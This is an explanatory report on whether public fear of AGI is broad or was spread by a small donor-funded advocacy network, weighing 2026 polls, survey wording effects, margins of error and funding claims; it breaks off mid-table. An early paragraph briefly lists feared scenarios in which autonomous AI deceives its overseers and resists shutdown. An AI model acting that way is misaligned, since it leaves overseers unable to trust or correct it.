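# How widely AGI is feared, and whether the fear comes from a small group of advocates

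## The two claims and what would count as evidence for them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person, though definitions vary. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a collection of interviews with people who worry about AGI, calls it "a slippery concept" and defines it more strictly, as technology that does whatever humans can do, and better. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group sceptical of talk about AGI, uses the term for hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities and warns against treating them as inevitable. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

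Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans. Existential risk also includes outcomes that people survive, chiefly a permanent loss of human control. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) uses p(doom) narrowly, to mean the probability of an extinction-level event. The news site Axios uses "doom" more loosely, and its *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several paths to it: people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow.

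The published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and time periods. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction at 10–20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a vaguer outcome with no date. None of these figures comes from counting past cases, as a crash rate does. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside interpret it as they would the odds given for a plane or a drug.

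### The claim that the fear is broad

Campaign groups, some politicians and part of the press hold that fear of AGI has spread through the public, and pollsters supply figures for this claim when they report that majorities are worried about AI. The claim gained force in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed the warning, and the post drew over 110 million views on X. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argued that the message was old but that people were now scared enough to believe it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

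View counts are a poor measure of fear because they don't show how many different people viewed something or whether they agreed with it. Endorsements are also a poor measure, because people may support a statement without sharing all the fears behind it. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, 2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side. All four had signed a declaration about keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, but the newspaper noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

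Campaigners have disagreed about how far the fear reaches. In 2023 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, said that extinction fears had "largely won the public debate". In April 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, still described a "massive awareness gap with the public" and was paying video creators to close it.

### The claim that a small network spread it

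AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign or do research to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Opponents often call them "doomers", which many of them dislike. Much of their money has come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

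In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported the argument for Fortune in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on the work of the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. She put the total at more than $1 billion and described the ecosystem as "top down" rather than "a grassroots movement."

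Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt essay *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* describes how money could produce public fear. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute launched an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By her account, nearly 90% of the institute's funds came from Elon Musk. The Center for AI Safety, which got over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy, launched a second letter that year, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both letters received heavy press coverage, and alarmed opinion pieces followed. Advocates then took the message to lawmakers. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute took part in the US Senate's AI forum, and Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture proposed a global "kill switch" for AI to the House of Lords.

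Most of this chain concerns donors, journalists and legislators, and anyone can check it against public records. Sacks added the last and weakest link, the claim that the campaign shaped ordinary citizens' views, and supported it with a poll in which people in China were far more positive about AI than Americans. Weiss-Blatt's own history gives the press a large role that no donor paid for. She dates a turning point to a New York Times column, published weeks before the first letter, about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. After the column, she says, news outlets competed for the most outlandish headline. She also observes that many who signed the first letter did not believe in an existential risk and wanted attention for other worries. In her newsletter, which Reletter's *AI PANIC* lists, she has written that extinction narratives "failed to resonate with the public".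 If so, the network bought influence over elites without frightening the population, and the distrust Sacks set out to explain must have another cause.

Open Philanthropy rejected the charge of spreading doom. Its spokesperson told Fortune that technology had drastically improved human well-being, that AI could speed up science and economic growth, and that it also posed "some unprecedented risks — a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The funder said its grants supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. This response addresses the accusation about its motives but does not dispute Weiss-Blatt's account of how large and concentrated the funding is.

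In the same article, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a harder problem for Sacks. Adelstein said that most people who fear AI fear cheating, bias and job losses, which the billionaires don't talk about. A campaign about extinction is an odd explanation for anger about jobs. Adelstein also doubted that hundreds of separate laboratories, nonprofits and blogs form a coordinated machine, since they can use the same language without acting together.

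Sacks has continued to make this argument. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury". In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reported that in September Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. He has also launched a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates.

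Some people who are not friends of the industry share the suspicion. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published by the political news site Talking Points Memo in October 2026, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, finds rationalists, effective altruists and "long-termists" everywhere, both among those who build AI and among those who warn about it. (Longtermism is the view that preventing catastrophes that would cut off humanity's future should take priority.) *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the warnings spread without a mastermind. In its account, frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, companies and commentators have learned to profit from that, and the warnings reinforce one another.

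### Four questions

The two claims contradict each other if the second means that only a small circle of advocates fears AGI. Sacks's version instead assumes that distrust of AI is widespread and offers a cause for it, so evidence of widespread worry cannot refute it. A few people can start a worry that many come to share. Coxon, for example, was one person writing one post. A worry can also stay rare despite generous funding, or become common without anyone promoting it.

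Four questions need separate answers. Breadth is the share of people who say they are worried when asked. Salience is how much the worry matters to people compared with their other concerns, which shows in what they name unprompted, rank first or vote on. Origin is where the worry came from. Justification is whether the danger warrants the worry.

A concern is often widely shared but not a priority for the people who hold it, because agreeing that something is alarming takes no effort. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper co-written by the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group, concedes that communication centred on existential risk has "not produced sustained mobilization". It cites obstacles such as people avoiding thoughts about death and seeing no link between extinction and their own lives. Such a public could report high levels of fear in polls and still do nothing about it.

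Both claims are also beliefs about what other people believe, or second-order beliefs. A politician who is sure that voters dread AGI, or that they have never heard of it, will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

### Why the source of a belief does not settle its truth

Even if Weiss-Blatt is right about every grant, the danger could still be real. Judging a claim solely by where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, classifies this as an error of relevance, because a claim's history can be informative without determining whether the claim is true. Boudry gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany adopted them, but that doesn't matter because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Adelstein made the same point about AI, arguing that some wealthy people taking a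 risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

The origin of a belief still matters to some arguments. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes reasoning from the best explanation of why people hold a belief to the likely truth of that belief. Anyone who thinks "so many researchers are worried that there must be something in it" is reasoning this way. The inference is good if the researchers worry because of what they have seen AI systems do, but weaker if they worry because donors paid for their posts and chose who would fill them. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) uses the same reasoning against religion. It suggests that if belief in gods comes from a mental habit of sensing hidden agents in rustling leaves, scientists who call that finding neutral about whether gods exist are only being polite.

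Knowing who funded the warnings can be a reason to give public alarm less weight as evidence of danger, but it cannot show that there is no danger. Likewise, a financial stake in AI can be a reason to give less weight to reassurance from investors such as Sacks, but it does not show that they are wrong.

An argument about whether the fear is justified has to address the danger itself. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, spending about 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile. A critic can dispute the value of a life, the 1%, or the assumption that the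 money would buy safety. The calculation doesn't depend on who funds the advocates. Funding could still matter indirectly, however, because the case for a risk of that size rests on what "many experts" believe, and one may ask whether donors influenced those beliefs.

### How surveys measure fear

A probability sample draws people at random from the population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel uses volunteers, usually online, and the pollster weights their answers by traits such as age, sex and education to match the population. Weighting corrects only for the traits used, so the results will still be biased if people who join panels are keener on technology than others of the same age and education. Opt-in panels also attract some people who click through carelessly for the reward, and even a few of them can make a rare answer look much more common than it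 is.

The margin of error measures how far a poll result is likely to be from the true share because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample it is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people. The true share lies within that distance of the result in 95 out of 100 samples. With 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way, and for a subgroup of 100 it is nearly 10 points. When two polls of 1,000 people each differ, the gap has to exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and many reported shifts in opinion are smaller than that. The formula doesn't account for bad wording or an unrepresentative panel, which can cause far larger errors that a bigger sample won't fix.

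Closed questions offer fixed answers, and open questions let people reply in their own words. A closed question about extinction suggests the idea to respondents, so it can measure how widespread the fear is but is nearly useless for measuring how salient it is. Open answers show what people already had in mind, but someone must sort them into categories. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted objections to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The most common theme was that other priorities mattered more, and some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war. Only 2.9% of the responses dismissed the fear as science fiction. Another two people, or 0.6%, said that AI cannot do harm because it has no physical form. That percentage implies a little over 300 responses in all. Small percentages of open answers can therefore represent only a few people.

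Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer says. It is strongest where people have no settled view, and many have never needed one on superintelligence. If 60% of respondents agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, and 55% of a second, randomly chosen group agree that it does not, at least 15 points of the combined agreement came from the question format. A result from a simple agree-or-disagree question therefore deserves less weight. Pollsters can limit the effect by making people choose between two opposed statements and by offering "not sure" as an answer.

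| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Closed questions with balanced wording, put to probability samples or carefully weighted panels | Whether the worry affects what anyone does |
| Salience | Open questions, rankings against other issues, votes, donations, protest | How many people would say they are worried if asked |
| Origin | Grant and spending records; the timing of changes in opinion; experiments that show a warning to a random half of participants | Whether the warning is true |
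| Justification | Research on AI systems and arguments about where the technology leads | How many people are afraid |

No single kind of evidence is enough to show where the fear comes from. Grant records show who paid for a message but reveal little about who believed it. Timing helps because funding can't have created a worry that was already common before the money arrived, although later campaigns may have strengthened it. Experiments isolate a warning's effect on the people who see it, usually measured within minutes. They don't show whether the effect lasts, or whether enough people ever saw such a warning to change opinion across a whole country.

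## What polls find when they ask about AI and human survival

Quinnipiac University, Politico and CBS News each polled Americans in September 2026 about whether AI could do grave harm. In all three polls, most people were worried or saw at least a moderate risk. The results came out in the weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which may have raised the figures.

### The three September polls

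The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It combines the 38% of American adults who were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac usually dials random telephone numbers, and for its July survey live interviewers called landlines and mobile phones (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The September poll is therefore probably the closest of the three to a probability sample, although most people who get such calls don't take part and weighting has to compensate for their absence.

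Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers worried people more. 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task without step-by-step instructions. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. Even if all of the 33% were also worried about human survival, they would make up only 45% of the 73% who were. So more than half of those worried about survival did not name autonomous AI as the greater danger. Some of them may fear it too, but the 73% doesn't measure how many Americans fear losing control of AI, because it also includes people worried about human misuse, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

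Politico's poll, run online by the London firm Public First on 13–15 September, asked 2,064 US adults how great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that it could, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so gave none of these answers.

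The top three answers add up to 63%, which both articles round up to "about two-thirds". Respondents were rating a risk, but Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), presents their answers as fear, and Landymore's headline presents them as terror. Someone who rates a risk as moderate, such as that of an earthquake, may be frightened by it or may rarely think about it.

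About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, however, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

The third poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), came out on 18 September and found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. CBS did not specify how serious the harm would be, so a system that emptied bank accounts or shut down a hospital's computers would qualify. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival without specifying how AI would cause it. A person could therefore agree with both and still not believe that autonomous AI will wipe out humanity.

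The margin of error accounts for little of the difference between such results. Public First gave ±2.2 points for Politico's poll, which matches the simple formula for 2,064 people. CBS News (2026) interviewed the same number of adults with YouGov in May and reported ±2.7 points. Weighting widens the margin because a sample provides less information than its size suggests when some people's answers count for more than others'. The design effect, *d*, measures this loss, and the margin becomes 1.96 × √(d × p(1−p)/n). CBS's margin implies a *d* of about 1.6. If Politico's poll had a similar design effect, its margin would also be about 2.7 points, still far smaller than the differences that wording produces.

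### How wording produces majorities and minorities

In two other 2026 polls, a minority of respondents worried about or expected similar outcomes. In a survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters said extinction from AI was likely, as Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

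The table ranks the answers from all four polls. Some polls appear more than once because a pollster can count only the strongest answer or add the milder ones to it.

| Poll (2026) | What a person had to say to count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
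| YouGov, February–March | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| Politico, September | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| Jain, for The Argument, May–June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September | Almost certain | 17% |
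| YouGov, February–March | Very concerned that a technology will end the human race | 14% |

Campaigners could truthfully say that nearly three quarters of Americans are concerned about AI and human survival, and their opponents that only about a quarter of voters think extinction is likely. Most of these figures can be consistent with each other. Suppose that about one American in six is nearly sure of extinction, another tenth think it more likely than not, and a larger group give it a small chance that still bothers them. The first two groups, about 27%, would then say extinction is likely, while all three would say they are concerned. Opinion may also have shifted between the spring polls and September, so differences in wording may not explain the whole gap.

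A 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, reported by Android Central, does not fit this picture: 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". That is almost double The Argument's figure, although both polls asked about likelihood. The samples differed, since The Argument polled registered voters. "Destroy humanity" is also looser than extinction, because it could describe a ruined society with survivors. Responses to another statement in the Yahoo/YouGov poll suggest a further cause. 60% said it was likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13% must have called both outcomes likely. They could believe that AI will do one and then the other, but some were probably using "somewhat likely" to mean "possible", or agreeing with whatever came next on the list.

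### Why "how concerned are you" is ambiguous

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility of AI ending the human race. Critics point out that people can take the question to mean either how worried they are, given how likely they think this is, or how bad it would be if it happened. Almost everyone thinks the end of the human race would be bad, so people who understand the question in the second way will say they are very concerned even if they think it is nearly impossible.

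People can say they are "very concerned" about AI causing human extinction even if they think it's unlikely. If they weigh how bad extinction would be by how likely they think it is, a 1% chance can be enough, because extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be. If they consider only how bad it would be, the probability doesn't matter. Someone who puts the chance at 60% would give the same answer. Many people are similarly concerned about house fires, and buy insurance and fit smoke alarms, but expect never to have one.

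People also answer the question they think the pollster meant. Some may say they are "very concerned" because they want companies to be careful or to be regulated, whatever the question literally asks. The critics expected this ambiguity to raise YouGov's figures only slightly. Quinnipiac's wording is more open to this problem because it asks about something that "could potentially" happen, which is true of many things that nobody expects.

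Quinnipiac's results from the spring fit this criticism. In its March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, Texas Scorecard (2026) reported. When the pollsters asked about human extinction in September, the total was 73%. If people had considered extinction separately and thought it much less likely, the September figure should have been much lower than the one for AI in general. The small difference suggests that many respondents were expressing general unease about AI both times, although the warnings in September may also have raised the second figure.

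Politico's scale only partly solves the problem. "Almost certain" describes a probability, but "moderate risk" also depends on the harm, since in ordinary speech a risk is bigger when the harm is bigger. A patient might call a 5% chance of dying in surgery a serious risk and a 5% chance of a headache afterwards no risk at all. People who called AI a moderate risk could therefore have had almost any probability in mind. Asking for a number would be clearer, ideally with a separate question about how much the possibility worries the person. However, many people aren't used to expressing beliefs as percentages, and an answer such as 50% can mean "no idea".

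### Asking about "a technology" instead of AI

YouGov's 41% comes from an online survey of 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March 2026, drawn from its opt-in panel. On the question about a technology ending the human race, 14% were very concerned, 26% somewhat, 26% not very and 19% not at all. (The two top answers add up to 41% before rounding.)

YouGov's total is 32 points below Quinnipiac's, even though YouGov asked about technology in general and Quinnipiac asked about AI. The broader question should produce the higher figure, because anyone concerned that AI will end humanity should, to be consistent, be concerned that a technology will. It also covers other threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

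People who didn't answer account for a little of this gap. About 14% of YouGov's respondents gave none of the four answers, compared with 2% of Quinnipiac's. People find it easier to skip a question on a screen than to tell an interviewer they have no view. Without these people, the concerned share is 48% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, still a gap of about 27 points.

Several other differences could account for the remainder. YouGov asked whether a technology "will" end the human race, a much stronger claim than that AI could potentially threaten survival. The term "AI" also reminds people of years of films and, by September, weeks of alarming news, in a way that "a technology" does not. The surrounding questions may have mattered too, because YouGov's survey covered many familiar problems, and far more people were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84%) and privacy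 (83%). These polls cannot separate the explanations, but a pollster could do so by giving each wording to a random half of one sample in the same week.

YouGov's figure is still useful as a lower estimate. Four in ten Americans said they were concerned that technology would end the human race, even though nobody had mentioned AI or given them a reason for alarm.

### Polls that advocates commission

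In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette. The firm polled 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, reaching some by text message and others through a panel. Its questions were closer to the subject of AGI than those in the September 2026 polls. The survey first defined "Expert-level AI" as AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and later defined "Superhuman AI" as AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

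Defining the terms helps people answer the same question, but the definitions also contained arguments. In the definition of superhuman AI, respondents read that many researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level systems, potentially within weeks. They also read that critics warn of "extreme risks" and supporters expect enormous benefits. After reading the definition, 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it.

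The 66% measures whether people think extinction would be a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, so it can include respondents who think extinction has no chance of happening. The 23% who called extinction a *bad* reason are harder to explain. Few of them can have meant that human extinction would be acceptable. Some presumably rejected the idea that it could happen, and others may have been confused by a scale on which "good" meant a good reason *not* to do something. Respondents' scores on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do give some support to the second explanation. Among people who did well on the test, 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop the technology, compared with 48% of those who did badly.

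In the same survey, half of adults thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". That condition explains much of the agreement, since nearly any powerful technology sounds dangerous without them. Someone who expects adequate safeguards could agree and still be optimistic about what will happen.

The AI Policy Institute, a US group that polls voters about advanced AI, describes its research as independent but presents the results as a case for regulation. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it leads with the majorities in both parties who support mandatory safety standards and the 86% who want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions, which the institute put to 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10–11 June. In one, 84% agreed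 and 7% disagreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of more powerful AI systems and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it. This question combines two claims, so someone who doubts the first but supports the second can't answer accurately. Its agree-or-disagree format also encourages people to agree.

Pollsters with no campaign group involved have got results up to 8 points apart when asking almost the same question about whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought so in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64% in October, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). An advocacy group's result would have to differ by more than 8 points before sponsorship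 became a likely explanation.

On the closest available matches, the advocates' figures differ little from those of other pollsters. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, close to the AI Policy Institute's 84%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% want strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% want minimal regulation to promote innovation. When the institute offered voters a choice between a formal safety review and light-touch oversight, 68% chose the review and 20% chose the lighter option. Support for the stricter option was 9 points higher in the institute's poll than in the Rutgers poll, a gap about the same as the spread among neutral pollsters. The policies in the two polls were also not identical.

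A third comparison points the other way, with the advocates asking the more demanding question and getting the lower number. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute found 65% support for a formal government safety review of advanced models, after presenting respondents with the opponents' case, including red tape, slower innovation and too much government control. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) also reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% did the opposite. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between helping companies innovate and reviewing their models for safety, 69% chose review and 19% chose innovation.

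A sponsor has far more influence through the choice of alternatives. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 people two questions, within minutes of each other, about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, which would last until research had shown that such systems were safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% against "no regulation" but lost by 66% to 21% against "regulatory guardrails". Its support fell by 42 points because the second question offered a moderate way to express worry. The institute published both results, but an organisation that published only one could claim either that most voters want to ban more powerful AI or that the ban is a fringe position, depending on which it chose.

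The news polls show a similar effect. When Politico offered two choices, 48% said AI was "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who backed a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen to slow down if that had been an option.

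University surveys can also look friendlier to AI because they ask about AI more broadly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, and others wanted it only once developers could confirm that it was controllable and safe. The first question includes chatbots and medical software, which a person can easily approve of while opposing machines that outthink everyone, so the difference in results is not evidence that either survey is biased.

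### How broad the worry is

If 17% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States think it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, as in Politico's poll, that is about 45 million people. Careless answers may inflate that figure, but even if two thirds of the group had answered at random, about 15 million would remain, far more people than work for or donate to AI safety groups. The claim that only a small network holds this fear is therefore wrong for the United States.

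The claim that most Americans fear AGI needs qualifying. Most say they are concerned about AI and human survival when a pollster raises it, and most see at least a moderate risk. Of these polls, only the Yahoo/YouGov one gives any sign that most Americans expect the catastrophe. The September questions were about "future AI systems", "advanced AI" and "AI models", so they don't show how many people were thinking of a machine as capable as a human.

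Some people may also have no view on human extinction until an interviewer asks, and then make one up. To check how stable opinions about AI are, the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a randomly recruited panel twice, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the answers that 1,241 people gave in February–March and again in June–July. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country over ten years and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions, and 0 would mean that the first answers didn't help predict the second. Opinions about AI's effects were therefore about as stable as reports of people's own behaviour, which would be unlikely if people were inventing their answers on the spot.

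Those opinions were also milder than the September headlines. In the summer wave of 1,320 adults, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% expected a positive one, and 35% chose a middle option of about equal good and bad. Quinnipiac's question about daily life had no such option in its published results, and 53% expected more harm than good. Annenberg did not ask about survival, and people may hold less stable views on extinction than on AI's general effects because they have less reason to think about it. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives this some support. Adults who scored lowest on AI knowledge were more likely than others not to have thought about AI's long-term effects on society, yet 70% of them said they were concerned about those effects.

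## How much the fear weighs against other concerns

Pollsters measure salience, or how much a worry weighs against a person's other concerns, mainly by asking people to pick the most important issues from a list, rank threats, or say in their own words what matters most. Americans have given AI low priority on each measure, and so have most of those who think it will probably wipe out humanity.

### Voters who expect extinction and put other issues first

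Most polls measure either how many people hold a fear or how much it matters to them compared with other issues. The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, measured both in the same people. Jain reported that 27% said human extinction from AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

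About 93% of the voters who think extinction likely (25 divided by 27) gave priority to something else. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact share could be anywhere from 89% to 96%.

About 2% of voters expected AI to kill everyone and also put it in their top two political priorities, which is 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% or so put AI in their top two, which is 5–6% of the other 73% of voters. Expecting extinction therefore seems to make little difference to whether a voter prioritises AI. The comparison is loose, because rounding matters a lot for a share as small as 2%, but at most about one in nine of the voters who expected extinction can have put AI in their top two. Most voters who prioritised AI probably had other reasons, such as jobs.

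The Argument's headline overstated the poll by saying that the 25% "don't care". Voters could pick only two issues, so one who picked prices and health care may still rank AI third.

### Where AI comes on lists of issues

The *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters for the US news outlet Puck, gave a similar result. Respondents chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16 in random order. AI was the first choice of 2% and the second choice of another 2%, tying with taxes for tenth place. The cost of living ranked highest with 45%, followed by political corruption with 30%.

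In the same survey, 39% thought AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity and 38% thought the opposite. Even if everyone who chose AI as an issue was among the 39%, about nine in ten of that group would still have chosen something else. Many respondents also had no opinion on AI policy. When asked how President Trump was handling AI, 22% were unsure, compared with 3% for the economy, immigration or foreign policy.

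Congressional staff also seem to think voters care less about AI than about other issues. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior staff, 6% named AI and data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most in the midterms, while 93% named inflation.

Some concern about AI can fall under other issues on a list. Someone who fears that AI will take their job could tick "jobs and the economy", as 22% of Puck's respondents did. The 4% includes only people who think of AI as an issue in its own right.

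AI's share is much higher when people can choose as many issues as they like. An AP-NORC poll asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October 2026 which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% included AI, while 85% included the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Respondents could add AI without dropping another issue, so the 35% partly reflects how many issues people chose. The gap between it and Puck's 4% therefore doesn't mean that AI has become nine times more important since July.

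Open questions avoid both problems because respondents see no list. In February 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important issue in their own words. The economy led with 23%, followed by immigration with 20% and politics with 12%. Social issues, the immigration agency ICE and Donald Trump each had between 7% and 9%. AI was not among these leading answers, which the service sorted with an AI tool. In late April, Napolitan News Service (2026) found that economic issues came first with or without a list. Economic issues also led when Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about.

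Percentages from open-ended questions depend on how researchers group the answers. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counted only answers that used exactly the same words. "Inflation" was the most common answer in every wave, yet only 6.1–7.5% of Americans gave it. Gallup merges related answers into broad categories and gets higher figures. A low percentage for AI would therefore mean little without its rank among other concerns.

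### AI among the threats to humanity

It might be fairer to compare AI with other things that could kill everyone than with prices or immigration. On 14–16 August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens to choose from a list up to three causes most likely to lead to human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and a meteor or asteroid with 22%. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, about level with a volcano or tsunami (15%).

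The limit of three choices does not fully explain that result. The percentages for all the causes add up to 208, so the 90% of people who gave an answer chose about 2.3 causes each on average. At least three in ten respondents must have chosen fewer than three, and few of them can have thought AI a likely cause but left it out for lack of room. Overlap between the causes may explain some of the result. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll were more worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone, and someone who fears an AI-designed virus might have ticked "a pandemic".

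AI also ranked low in an older survey by Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that published the results on the effective altruism movement's online forum. It surveyed 2,444 US adults through an online panel in April 2023 and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole population would answer. It estimated that 4% would choose AI as the single most likely cause of extinction, the lowest share among the five specific threats listed. A pandemic was next lowest at 8%, while nuclear war had 42%.

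In 2023, Rethink Priorities let respondents choose one threat, and 4% chose AI. In 2025, YouGov allowed three choices, and 16% included AI. Allowing more choices most increases the figures for threats that many people rank second or third, so the rise is not evidence that fear of AI quadrupled.

| Survey | What respondents chose | AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% | Nuclear war, 42% |
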